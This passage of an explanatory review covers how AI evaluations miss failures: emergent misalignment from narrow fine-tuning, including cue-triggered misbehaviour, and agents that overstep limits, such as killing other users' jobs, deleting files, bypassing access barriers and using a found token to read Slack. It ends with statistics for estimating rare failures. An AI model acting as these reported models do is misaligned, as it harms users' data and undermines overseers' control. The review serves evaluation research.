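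Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the GPT-4o experiment with the eight questions and counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100. The insecure-code model gave such answers 7.5% of the time, which is well below 20% but much more often than the secure-code model's 0.2%. Such rates depend on which model judges the answers and where the researchers set the threshold.

The harm varied by question. The insecure-code model's average alignment score was 65.9% when it was asked for its wish, against 98.0% for the control. On the message about boredom, the scores were 94.9% and 97.4%. The questions that best exposed the problem were harmless but unusual, since few people ask a chatbot what it would do with unlimited power. So neither the 20% nor the 7.5% estimates how often the model would fail in daily use.

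### Whether a test of harmful requests would have raised the alarm

Schreiber and Goldstein also ran the models on StrongREJECT, a benchmark that measures how often a model refuses harmful requests. The table compares these results with those from other tests, and higher scores are better. They gave no score for the original GPT-4o on the two sets of open questions.

| Test | Trained on insecure code | Trained on secure code | Original GPT-4o |
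|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 98.1% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Eight open questions | 84.1% | 95.7% | – |
| 48 open questions | 83.4% | 89.9% | – |
| Truthfulness | 63.5% | 83.0% | 75.5% |
| Avoiding deception | 26.9% | 50.0% | 51.4% |

A developer who looked only at refusals would have seen the model still refuse 98.1% of harmful requests, down from 99.0%. Distinguishing that drop from chance takes well over 1,000 answers from each model, and even then the developer would probably have concluded only that refusals had slipped slightly. By comparison, 100 answers to the eight open questions would contain seven or eight misaligned ones on average.

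The truthfulness test would also have revealed the problem, although comparing the insecure-code model with the secure-code control exaggerates the damage. Training on secure code raised the score above the original GPT-4o's, so the insecure-code model scored 19.5 points below the control but 12 points below the original.

For this model, then, a test made up only of harmful requests and scored by refusals would almost certainly have missed the problem. That doesn't hold for every model that misbehaves broadly after narrow training. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause the effect, including bad advice, and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour. They left out test items on the same subject as the training data. They expressed each change as a share of the room that remained for the model to get worse:

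Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

Here r is the rate before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards. A rise from 20% to 60% gives Δ = 0.5.

Dangerous content from one of the models, Ministral-3-14B, rose by an average of 0.64 on this scale, although part of the rise may come from a general loss of ability. A test that graded the model's answers to harmful requests would have easily detected the change. Refusal counts were a poor signal, even though harmful requests exposed much of the damage in this study. Ministral-3-14B's average refusal rate fell by only 6.3 percentage points, and three of the eight models refused slightly more often after training.

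The same study weakens the case for relying on a few innocent questions. Averaged over the eight open models, training on insecure code produced a misalignment rate of 0.00 on Betley's eight questions but raised discrimination by 0.18. Training on misleading mathematics answers also produced a rate of 0.00 but raised deception by 0.31. A tester who replaced a refusal benchmark with those eight questions would have cleared both sets of models.

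### Harmful answers that need a cue

Developers have tried to prevent the effect by mixing harmful training examples with good ones. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that a model trained this way can behave well until something in the prompt resembles the harmful examples.

The researchers mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations in various proportions and fine-tuned GPT-4o on each mixture. The resulting models gave misaligned answers to the eight standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. The researchers then added a system prompt that told the models to write their answers inside a Python template. On the same questions, the rate rose to 22.3% for the model trained on 20% insecure code and to 25.0% for the one trained on 90%. GPT-4.1, a later model, reached 43.3% at the highest proportion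 of insecure code.

The cue can be a subject as well as a format. Another experiment trained GPT-4o on recipes, and only recipes for fish or seafood contained a poisonous ingredient. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, the model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions and did as well as the original model on a truthfulness test. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned feeling bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, and 4.3% were misaligned when the user asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry.

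Training on good examples afterwards did not reliably remove the problem. After further training on 10,000 helpful conversations, models that had learned from insecure code could pass the standard questions and still misbehave when the prompt contained coding cues. Dubiński and colleagues also re-examined the educational control, which had seemed to show that the user's purpose mattered. GPT-4.1 trained on that data gave misaligned answers when the prompt included cues such as a statement that the task was educational.

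A random sample of ordinary prompts can easily miss a fault this narrow. If one conversation in 1,000 is about fish or the sea, and the model gives a harmful answer in 5% of those, a random sample of 3,000 conversations has about an 86% chance of containing no harmful answer.

A tester who knows what went into the training data can do much better. With the fishing-trip question, about nine in 100 answers would be misaligned. This is a good argument for choosing test prompts deliberately, but the prompt looks harmless, so the reason to choose it has to come from the training data. The developer must also know about the bad examples, because one who had overlooked a batch of poisonous recipes would have no reason to ask about fishing.

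### How general the effect is

Training on data other than insecure code can also cause broad misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced sets of wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. Training GPT-4o on any of these sets made it broadly misaligned, while training it on correct answers in the same fields did not. Subtle mistakes, which a person checking the data is more likely to miss, caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones.

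In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a user says they need money quickly and asks for ten ideas. The original GPT-4o suggests freelance work first, but after training on bad advice about car maintenance, it suggests robbing a bank first.

Wang and colleagues got similar results when they used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for wrong answers. They also mixed good and bad data, and found that 25% subtly wrong answers in health advice were enough to cause misalignment on their questions, while code needed about 75% bad data. Their data was artificial, but a developer who collects advice from an unreliable source could end up with a quarter of it wrong by accident.

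The effect is less consistent in open models. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 of them on insecure code, with two training runs each. Only two models, with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters, showed the effect on both runs, and three others showed it on one. Across the 12 models and GPT-4o, larger models tended to deteriorate more, with a correlation of 0.67, though a few very large models account for much of that correlation. Domingues and colleagues found no clear link with size, but their largest model had 70 billion parameters.

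The choice of data matters at least as much. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned on the main test. That test included questions about people's safety, which are closer to medical advice than to programming, so the overlap accounts for some of the difference.

Models trained on code usually learned the task before they became misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies during training and looked for the last one that was no worse than its secure-code counterpart. In five of the seven runs that produced the effect, stopping early could avoid it and keep at least 90% of the coding skill. This didn't work for medical advice, where the misalignment appeared much earlier. Early stopping also requires a test that can detect the misalignment, and a developer using only the refusal benchmark would not know when to stop.

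Some researchers doubt that the effect is as robust as the early papers implied. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced it but found it highly sensitive to minor features of the data. At first, a few good examples seemed to realign the models almost immediately, but much of this recovery depended on the length of the responses. When the researchers evened out the lengths, the models repeatedly became misaligned and recovered. This is a reason for caution about Wang and colleagues' result, in which about 120 examples of secure code brought a misaligned GPT-4o almost back to normal. A quick recovery on the test questions may not mean that training has undone the original change.

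### What might explain it

Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to characters that a model learns from its original training text, including villains, cheats and sarcastic advisers as well as helpful experts. When the new examples are all bad answers, training strengthens a bad character that would give them. That character also has habits unrelated to code, which then appear in other answers.

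To test this, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. They compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning and looked for features that had become more active. One, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Amplifying that feature made the original model give misaligned answers. Suppressing it in the fine-tuned models reduced the misalignment, though not always to zero.

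These interventions are good evidence that the feature helps cause the behaviour, but it doesn't fully explain it. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* shows that other features weaken during the harmful training, and that strengthening some of them again can restore good behaviour. Weakening them in the original model often did little, so their loss alone doesn't seem to cause the behaviour.

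Another explanation is that behaving badly in general is easier to learn than behaving badly only in code. *Follow the Gradient* summarises earlier findings that different harmful datasets push models towards a common internal representation of misalignment. The general behaviour fits the examples with less error and is more stable. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) considers whether the spread is surprising at all, given that the original model may already represent the training examples and the later questions as similar.

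If that is right, a tester might be able to predict which questions will get bad answers. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded the activity that each test question produced in a model before the harmful training, and used it to predict how well aligned the answers would be afterwards. A tester could then choose questions that look innocent to a person but produce activity in the model similar to that produced by the new training data.

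These explanations overlap. Domingues and colleagues note that researchers have supported them with different models, datasets and code, so nobody has yet tested them fairly against one another.

The toxic-persona feature could still be useful in testing before anyone settles the matter. In Wang and colleagues' mixtures, it became more active when only 5% of the data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. It also became more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored 0% on their main misalignment test but was more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, which that test did not measure. However, the researchers found the feature by studying models they already knew were misaligned, and they don't know how well the method would find a kind of misbehaviour nobody had seen.

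### Comparing the two cases

OpenAI wanted replies that users would rate more highly, and the researchers wanted a model that wrote insecure code. Both succeeded, but the training also damaged the models' answers to casual questions and requests for personal advice. A tester who judged these prompts by appearance would have called them safe.

GPT-4o's flattery reached real users and is the stronger evidence about how a developer makes release decisions. The insecure-code experiments used deliberately bad data, but their control models make the cause much clearer than in GPT-4o's case, where OpenAI changed several things at once.

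The cases also call for different tests. In April 2025, OpenAI already had ordinary conversations and needed someone to grade them for flattery. With the model trained on insecure code, the tester had to ask something other than a forbidden request, though many graders would then recognise advice to commit violence as harmful. With the recipe model, the tester also had to mention fish.

A record of what changed in training would help with all of these. If training put new weight on users' approval, testers have reason to try questions where the honest answer is unwelcome, such as whether to send an angry letter. If it added coding data, they have reason to ask ordinary questions both with and without a request for code. Testers should also put the same questions to the previous model, because a flattering reply may look acceptable until someone reads it beside the older model's answer.

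## Agents that cause harm while carrying out harmless instructions

In early 2026, a researcher at Anthropic asked an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to end an evaluation job that had stopped producing useful results. The model shut down every similar evaluation on the server, including other users' jobs. It did so despite specific warnings to be careful, according to Anthropic.

A tester who judged only the request would find nothing wrong with it, because stopping a useless job is routine. The harm came from how the model stopped it. A model that can act can usually carry out an instruction in many ways. An agent told to free up disk space could empty the recycle bin or delete a folder of family photographs.

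Anthropic had held the model back for a 24-hour alignment review before allowing wide internal use. Its automated audits did not clearly show how serious such incidents could be, because they imitated long sessions on networked computers poorly. Anthropic later observed a few dozen significant incidents inside the company, nearly all with earlier versions of the model.

On every test of the models' inclinations, all versions of Mythos Preview looked less risky than Opus 4.6. Anthropic blames the incidents mainly on the model's greater ability, which led staff to give it more access and check it less often. A model that fails half as often per task but does three times as many tasks will cause 50% more failures, and each failure can do more damage if the model has wider access.

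### Searching for harmless instructions that go wrong

In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such failures in computer-use agents, which operate a computer much as a person does. They call behaviour unintended if it is unsafe, departs from what the user wanted and arises from a harmless instruction, with nobody trying to manipulate the agent. In their example, a user wants a restricted account for remote access, and the agent turns on password logins for the whole machine, making it easier to attack.

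The researchers' definition excludes ordinary slips, such as clicking Delete instead of Save. The agent must have worked towards the harmful outcome, and they look for evidence of this in its written reasoning, if there is any.

Their search tool, AutoElicit, starts from tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer work. A model proposes a harm that could plausibly occur during a task, then changes the instruction slightly to make that harm more likely, for example by leaving out a limit or giving the agent more discretion. If the agent carries out the new instruction without causing harm, another model analyzes the attempt and rewords the instruction again, for up to ten rounds.

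The researchers began with 361 pairs based on 66 tasks. Each pair consisted of a possible harm and a reworded instruction. The table shows how often the search succeeded when GPT-5 did the rewording.

| Agent | Operating-system tasks | Tasks across several applications |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.5% | 60.8% |
| OpenAI's Operator | 81.6% | 67.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.0% | 86.7% |

The automatic evaluator rated the harm as high or critical for about 9% to 15% of the starting pairs, depending on the agent and the type of task.

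To keep the instructions realistic, three models scored each new wording on six criteria before the agent received it. The criteria included whether a user might plausibly write it, whether it had a realistic safe interpretation and whether it avoided asking for the harm. The models' scores agreed only moderately.

Researchers who reviewed a sample of runs by hand agreed with the evaluator on 79.5% of those it had rated harmful and 49 of 50 it had rated harmless. In a separate test of Opus 4.5, using cases that had caused the worst harm with Haiku, the evaluator reported harm in 93.3% of the operating-system cases, but people confirmed only 56.7%. The rates in the table are therefore probably too high, though a large share of the failures were real.

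To check whether the rewording had caused the harm, the researchers ran each original instruction five times. For Haiku and Operator, they kept only tasks with no harmful runs. This filter is weak, because an agent that did harm in 20% of runs would still pass about a third of the time. They did not apply the filter to Opus 4.5, so its higher rates don't show that it is less safe than Haiku.

Repeated attempts also raise the success rate. If an agent did harm in 10% of runs whatever the wording, ten attempts would produce harm at least once 65% of the time. Between 69% and 86% of the successes needed at least one further rewording, but this could be because the wording improved or because the agent had more chances to fail.

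A test on other agents is better evidence, because the wording was already fixed. Jones and colleagues took 117 instructions that people had verified and gave each one to seven other agents three times. The share of instructions that led to harm at least once ranged from 35.0% for EvoCUA-32B to 53.8% for OpenCUA-72B, both open models. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was 41.0%. Because each of those instructions could have led to harm in one, two or all three runs, between about 12% and 35% of EvoCUA-32B's individual runs were harmful. The instructions exposed a weakness that many agents share. Vague requests to clean something up, for example, repeatedly led agents to delete too much.

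### Harmful additions to useful answers

Similar failures occur when a model only gives advice. *Exploring the Secondary Risks of Large Language Models* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "secondary risk" for a response that does what a harmless prompt asked but also causes harm. The term excludes jailbreaks, where the user wants something harmful, and invented answers that leave the task undone.

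A model can respond harmfully to a harmless instruction in at least two ways. In an excessive response, the model completes the task and then adds something harmful, such as risky deletion commands after sound advice on freeing disk space. In speculative advice, the model guesses at something the user didn't ask for and recommends it, such as joining high-risk drug trials when the user wants to earn more.

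Chen and colleagues argue that training can encourage both types, because it rewards thorough answers and relies on an imperfect safety signal. In their model of training, the best solution gives response r to prompt x with a probability proportional to

π₀(r | x) × exp(R(x, r) / β)

Here π₀ is the response's probability before this stage of training, R is its total reward after any safety penalty, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. If a harmful addition makes an answer look more helpful and the safety signal misses it, R rises and training makes the longer answer more likely.

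The paper uses this setup to show that harmful responses keep a probability above zero. That result is weak because the exponential is never zero, so this kind of training can't completely remove any response the original model could give, even one with a heavy safety penalty. The argument holds whether harmful responses occur in one conversation in ten or one in a billion.

To measure the problem, the researchers built SecRiskBench, which has 650 harmless instructions, each paired with an example of the harm that might follow. Language models wrote most of the material. Three people reviewed 200 of the pairs and judged 93.5% of them valid. A search program called SecLens then combined and altered prompts over many rounds, keeping those that scored well for causing harm, completing the task and sounding natural.

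Chen and colleagues report results for 16 models, including nine text models from before mid-2025. With randomly sampled prompts, the rate of excessive responses ranged from 13.2% for Claude 3.7 to 25.5% for Gemma 2 27B. After the search, those two models' rates were 58.4% and 75.8%. Their rates of speculative advice rose from 10.5% to 50.7% for Claude 3.7 and from 23.8% to 67.5% for Gemma 2 27B. Human annotators found similar rates. When the researchers tested four models as agents, the search succeeded about half the time.

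The optimised prompts also worked on other models, though less often. Those developed on GPT-4o succeeded 45.7% of the time on Llama 3.3 70B.

Even the random figures don't estimate how often failures occur in daily use, because the researchers built the benchmark around subjects where a harmful addition was likely.

### How common the failures are

Both studies show that harmless instructions can lead to harm, but not how often this happens in use. The overall rate depends on how common each instruction is and how often the agent causes harm when it receives it. A search for instructions that often lead to harm does not measure how common those instructions are.

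Suppose a search finds a wording that leads to harm half the time. That wording causes 500 failures per million instructions if one instruction in 1,000 uses it, but only one failure per 20 million if one in 10 million does. The search result would be the same in both cases. Reweighting can't correct for this, because nobody knows how likely the search was to reach any given wording.

OpenAI's replay of its employees' coding tasks comes closer to measuring how common these failures are. About one in 1,600 of GPT-6 Astra's tasks received a serious flag. In one flagged task, the user asked only for an investigation of duplicate notifications, but OpenAI reports that the model found a service's secret access token and used it to read Slack messages without asking for permission. These rates aren't directly comparable with AutoElicit's, because the agents, tasks and definitions of harm all differ.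 Still, AutoElicit's rates of 60% to 87% probably exceed the failure rate in daily work by a very large factor.

Whether an instruction found by search still counts as ordinary is debatable. The user wants nothing harmful, and someone could plausibly write the same words. But the tester kept that wording because it caused a failure, which makes it a contested prompt even if it looks innocent. AutoElicit's quality checks assess whether a person might write an instruction, but not how many people do.

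AutoElicit's instructions are probably more realistic than SecLens's, because AutoElicit requires each wording to pass a quality check before the agent runs it, whereas SecLens weights harm ten times as heavily as unnatural wording when it scores a prompt. A plausible instruction is enough for deciding what to fix, since a service with millions of users will eventually receive many unusual ones. To estimate how much harm to expect, a developer could search its logs for real instructions that leave out the same kind of detail, such as requests to "clean up" that name no folder, and replay a random sample.

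### Tests for accidental destruction

After the incidents with Mythos Preview, Anthropic built two tests for reckless actions. In one, the agent takes over a half-finished task that is hard to complete without side effects. It is under time pressure and can't ask anyone for guidance. Another model simulates the results of its commands. The test also counts cases where the agent gives up without looking properly for a safe solution, so an agent can't get a perfect score by doing nothing. The final version of Mythos Preview took destructive actions in 0.3% of cases and gave up this way in another 0.5%.

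For the other test, Anthropic took real coding sessions in which a model had done something destructive, cut each one off just before that point and had the models choose the next action. Mythos Preview was less destructive than Opus 4.6, but how much less depended heavily on which model's sessions Anthropic used. Both models repeated the destructive behaviour less than half the time. In June, Anthropic reported that a later model, Mythos 5, still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of users' goals.

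OpenAI tests whether a coding agent can finish its work without overwriting a user's changes. In the April card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI also reported a harder test, where the agent must undo its own changes after a long session and leave the user's alone. GPT-5.3-Codex scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 on the standard test (0.88 against 0.86) but preserved the user's work in only 8% of the harder cases, compared with 53% for GPT-5.4. A good score on one kind of accidental damage therefore doesn't rule out very poor performance on another.

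In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 on avoiding overwrites, compared with 0.88 for GPT-5.5. When OpenAI also required the agent to complete the task correctly, both models scored 0.44. OpenAI's system card also describes a user who authorised the deletion of three virtual machines. The agent couldn't find them where it looked, so it chose three others without asking, stopped their active processes and deleted working files. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work might be lost.

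Customers also lost data. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* reports that the investor Matt Shumer lost almost all the files on his Mac while using full-access mode, which lets the agent run commands on the computer. The Decoder reports that OpenAI acknowledged "a handful" of cases in which GPT-5.6 deleted files. The model had tried to change a setting for a temporary directory and accidentally wiped the user's home directory.

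OpenAI called this an honest mistake. If it was, it would fall outside Jones and colleagues' definition, which excludes mistakes made while pursuing the right goal. That distinction is useful for studying why agents misbehave, but a test of how safe an agent is to use should count these mistakes too, because the user loses the files either way.

In September, OpenAI published results from tests of agents in simulated workplaces with email, messaging, browsing and sales software. The tasks had ambiguous instructions and easily confused files or accounts, but each could be completed safely. Without a policy telling the agent when to ask for confirmation, GPT-5.6 Sol took destructive actions in 2.9% of tests and GPT-6 Astra in 0.0%. With the policy, which users get by default, the rate was 0.0% for both.

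Other kinds of harm were more common. Even with the policy, Astra made unauthorised transactions in 4.3% of the relevant tests and disclosed data improperly in 4.5%. In a separate test of mostly low-stakes barriers, such as a denied request for access, Astra tried to get around the barrier in 19% of runs and Sol did so in 64%.

OpenAI deliberately made the workplace tests difficult, so none of these figures estimates how often an agent causes harm in normal use. By the rule of three, the failure rate on such tasks could still be as high as about 0.3% even if an agent had no failures in 1,000 tests. Sol's 0.0% came from office and browser tasks with a confirmation policy, while the reported deletions of home directories happened when GPT-5.6 had full access to the user's computer.

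## Estimating failures too rare to sample directly

If a coding agent wipes a user's home directory once in a million tasks, a tester would have to grade about 50 million ordinary tasks to see 50 such failures. Importance sampling, which oversamples risky inputs and then corrects for the oversampling, can cut that number by a factor of thousands. The correction works only if every kind of input on which the model fails has some chance of being sampled. A set of contested prompts doesn't meet this condition because it excludes inputs presumed safe, and the model can fail on those too.

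### The estimator and the coverage condition

Suppose that input x makes up a share p(x) of real use and that the model fails on it with probability f(x). The prevalence of failure is the sum over all inputs:

P = Σ p(x) f(x)

The tester draws inputs from another distribution, q(x), called the proposal distribution, and gives each one a weight:

w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

An input that the tester draws 100 times as often as users send it therefore counts for a hundredth as much. If yᵢ is 1 when response i fails and 0 when it passes, the estimate from n draws is

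P̂ = (1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ) yᵢ

The tester draws x with probability q(x), and it then adds w(x) f(x) on average. The expected value of the estimate is therefore

Σ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × f(x) = Σ p(x) f(x) = P

The estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average, because the two q(x) terms cancel. If the tester never draws an input, q(x) is zero and the terms can't cancel. That input drops out of the sum, and the estimate falls short by its contribution, p(x) f(x). The coverage condition is therefore that q(x) must be above zero wherever p(x) f(x) is. A tester may leave out inputs on which the model never fails, but only after establishing that this is so.

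A test of only contested prompts sets q(x) to zero for every presumed-safe input, so in the earlier chatbot example the estimate was 0.02% instead of the true 0.07%, even with the contested results weighted correctly.

A test that scores only contested prompts doesn't measure failures on other inputs. Two models that behave identically on contested prompts get the same score, even if one never fails elsewhere and the other fails on half of all questions about recipes.

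The average weight provides a partial check. It is 1 when the proposal covers all traffic. In the chatbot example it would be 0.01, which means the proposal cannot sample 99% of traffic. The average doesn't show whether the model fails on that traffic.

### Drawing a fixed share from real traffic

Statisticians protect against gaps with a defensive mixture. The tester always draws a share α of the inputs from real traffic and takes the rest from a distribution r(x) that concentrates on risky inputs:

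q(x) = α p(x) + (1 − α) r(x)

The second term can't be negative, so q(x) is at least α p(x) and no weight can exceed 1/α. If half the draws come from real traffic, the largest possible weight is 2. Every input that users send also has some chance of selection, so the coverage condition holds.

The limit on the weights also limits how much a bad guess about where the risks are can increase the estimate's error. The variance of the estimate is at most (P/α − P²)/n, compared with (P − P²)/n for plain random sampling. If failures are rare and half the draws go to inputs that never fail, the standard error is about 1.4 times that of a random sample of the same size. Without the ordinary share, one failure on an input that the tester hardly ever draws could have a weight in the thousands and dominate the estimate.

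Suppose 1 in 10,000 of an agent's tasks is a request to clean up a shared server, and the agent does damage in 1% of these clean-ups. Clean-ups then cause one failure per million tasks overall. A tester grades 10,000 tasks, half of them clean-ups and half drawn from ordinary traffic.

The tester draws server tasks about 5,000 times as often as users request them, so each has a weight of about 0.0002. The 5,000 server tasks should produce about 50 failures, which makes the estimated failure rate 50 × 0.0002 / 10,000, or one in a million. A count of 50 typically varies by about 7 by chance, so the standard error is about 14% of the estimate. Plain random sampling would need 50 million tasks to match that precision.

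Now suppose that requests to rename photographs, which nobody suspects, cause just as many failures. They too make up 1 in 10,000 tasks and go wrong 1% of the time, so the true failure rate is two in a million. The 5,000 ordinary draws have a 0.5% chance of including one of these photograph failures. In the other 99.5% of tests, the estimate stays near one in a million, half the true rate. The tester still calculates a standard error of 14%.

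When a photograph failure does appear, it has a weight of 2, and the estimate jumps to about 201 in a million, roughly 100 times the truth. These rare jumps keep the estimate right on average, but someone who runs the test only once can't rely on that average. Across many repeated tests, the estimates would have a standard deviation of about 14 in a million, about 100 times the standard error the tester calculates.

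With no failures in 5,000 tasks, the ordinary half has its own upper bound of about 600 failures per million, by the rule of three. The tester should therefore report two figures, about one failure per million from server tasks and up to 600 per million from the rest. Over 10 million tasks, that is about 10 failures on servers and as many as 6,000 elsewhere. Lowering the second figure to one per million would still take about 3 million ordinary tasks without a failure, so importance sampling does not reduce the testing needed for risks that nobody suspects.

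Using all 10,000 draws on server tasks would reduce the standard error only from 14% to 10% and would give no bound on failures in other tasks. Keeping half the draws for ordinary tasks is therefore better, unless the tester only wants to decide whether the agent may work on servers.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula that separates the two sources of error in this example. The squared standard error, as a share of the squared true rate, is

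(1/n) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

r is the share of the tester's draws that fail, and D measures how far the mix of failures in the sample departs from the mix in real use. With only server failures, r is 0.005 and D is zero, which gives the 14% standard error. Including the photograph failures raises D to about 2,500 and the standard error to seven times the true rate. But the tester can't see this in the data, because D looks like zero in a sample without any photograph failures.

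Yang and colleagues show the same thing in a small simulation. Their proposal distribution favoured one side of the failure region, and most batches missed the other side, so estimates of D were far too low. They conclude that the weights of observed samples cannot be used to certify that a proposal covers failures nobody has seen.

### Estimating rare failures across inputs

Researchers have tried to automate the choice of proposal distribution. Some study how failures vary across inputs, which can help identify inputs that a tester wrongly presumed safe. Others keep one prompt fixed and estimate how often random sampling from the model produces a bad answer.

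Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, posed the problem that much of the later work builds on. They wanted to estimate how often a random input makes a model choose a particular next token (a word or part of a word) when the true rate is between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The tokens were arbitrary stand-ins for a dangerous output.

The researchers used three small models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of artificial text, such as English words in random order. A program picked each token independently, so the researchers knew exactly how likely every input was. They found the true rates by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each estimation method was then limited to about 65,000 runs.

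Two of the methods use importance sampling. One calculates which tokens push the model towards the target and draws those tokens more often at each position. The other takes a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time, so it can capture the effects of token combinations.

Two more methods record the model's internal activity on random inputs and extrapolate from it, without searching for an input that produces the target. One fits a normal curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. The other splits each recorded activity into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, which turns 65,000 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

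The table shows each method's average loss, where lower is better. If R is the true rate divided by the estimate, the loss is R − ln(R) − 1. An exact estimate scores 0, one that is ten times too high scores 1.4, and one that is ten times too low scores 6.7.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same estimate for every target | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Normal curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
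| Recombined activity | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, position by position | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best at every model size. Its random-walk version worked better than the other on the larger models, probably because their answers depend more on combinations of tokens.

Wu and Hilton still see a case for methods that don't search. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, which scrambles an input into a code. Finding an input that produces a given code is practically impossible, but anyone can estimate the code's probability by treating the output as random. A search that finds no such input would put that probability at zero. Recombining activity avoids the search, but it assumes that the two parts it recombines are independent. Its accuracy stopped improving with more samples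 while it was still worse than importance sampling, which suggests that the assumption was wrong.

Before scoring, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates, partly because an estimate of zero makes the loss infinite. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that someone testing a real model has no true rates to fit the formula to. Without the adjustment, both kinds of importance sampling often gave estimates of zero for the rarest targets.

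These zero estimates came from methods that satisfy the coverage condition. Both methods multiply an input's real probability by an exponential, which is never zero, so they could eventually draw every input. But in 65,000 runs, they often found no input that produced the target. The condition guarantees that estimates are correct on average over endless repetitions, but a single test of practical size can still miss every failure.

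Parulekar and Liu replaced the loss with one that stays finite at zero and lets the tester set how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. They also added a method that estimates a tiny probability as the product of larger ones. It starts with many samples of internal activity, keeps those that come closest to producing the target, varies them and repeats with a stricter cut-off. If a tenth of the samples survive each of six rounds, the estimate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

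The best method depended on how heavily each kind of error counted. When underestimates and overestimates counted about equally, the new method was the most accurate on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with recombined activity on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, recombined activity did best because it tends to overestimate. A developer might prefer that bias when deciding whether to release a model, but might not when deciding which of many alarms to investigate first.

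The new method may reach internal activity that no possible input would produce, so it could count failures that no user could cause. The benchmark is also unreliable for the rarest targets. At a rate of one in a billion, 4.3 billion runs contain only about four occurrences, so the rate treated as true has an error of about 48%.

### Forecasting the worst of many queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), a different group from the Jones and colleagues who built AutoElicit, studied commercial Claude models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, using a method that doesn't require access to model weights. They draw queries from a single distribution and measure each query's probability of producing the behaviour. They then use the highest probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest probabilities in a much larger deployment.

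Small chances of failure add up across queries. If query i fails with probability pᵢ, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. Jones and colleagues found that this combined risk could be high even when no single query was likely to fail.

The forecast uses extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. The researchers convert each query's failure probability p into a score, s = −ln(−ln p). Among the riskiest queries, they expect the share that scores above s to follow a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

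ln(share of queries above s) ≈ a × s + b

They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. Suppose that one query in 100 fails at least 0.1% of the time and one in 1,000 fails at least 1% of the time. On this line, −ln p shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase in the number of queries. They would therefore forecast that one query in 10,000 fails at least 4.6% of the time, and one in 100,000 at least 13%.

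The first experiments used contested queries, which a model had written to ask for dangerous chemical or biological information. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Their average error was 1.7 powers of ten, so some must have missed by far more than a factor of ten. A simpler forecast, which fitted a normal curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten and was too low 72% of the time.

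Another experiment is closer to the problem of presumed-safe inputs. Claude wrote 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and the researchers tested whether any of them made Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. They forecast how often a prompt would make the bad answer more likely than the good one, using only tests in which none had. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 11 on average, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler forecast. This is good evidence that a test without failures can still contain information about rare ones, though multiple-choice answers may not match what a model does in open-ended work.

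The forecasts assume that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution. A dangerous kind of query that makes up 1 in 10,000 real queries will usually be missing from a test of 1,000. The ten highest scores then come from other kinds of query, and the line fitted to them may not predict failures on the dangerous kind. A test made up only of contested queries still misses failures on queries presumed safe, because extending its line only forecasts results for more contested queries.

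Jones and colleagues note that a direct search for failures has different weaknesses, since it can find failures too rare for any user to encounter and miss others by searching the wrong inputs.

### Estimating rare outputs from a fixed prompt

Methods that keep the prompt fixed can measure how often a model fails on a request the tester has already thought of. They don't show which other requests need testing, so a tester who never thinks of the photograph tasks won't use these methods on them.

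Yang and colleagues created their proposal distribution by training a copy of the model to produce a chosen rare event more often, with a penalty for departing too far from the original. They then sampled from the copy and weighted each output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy.

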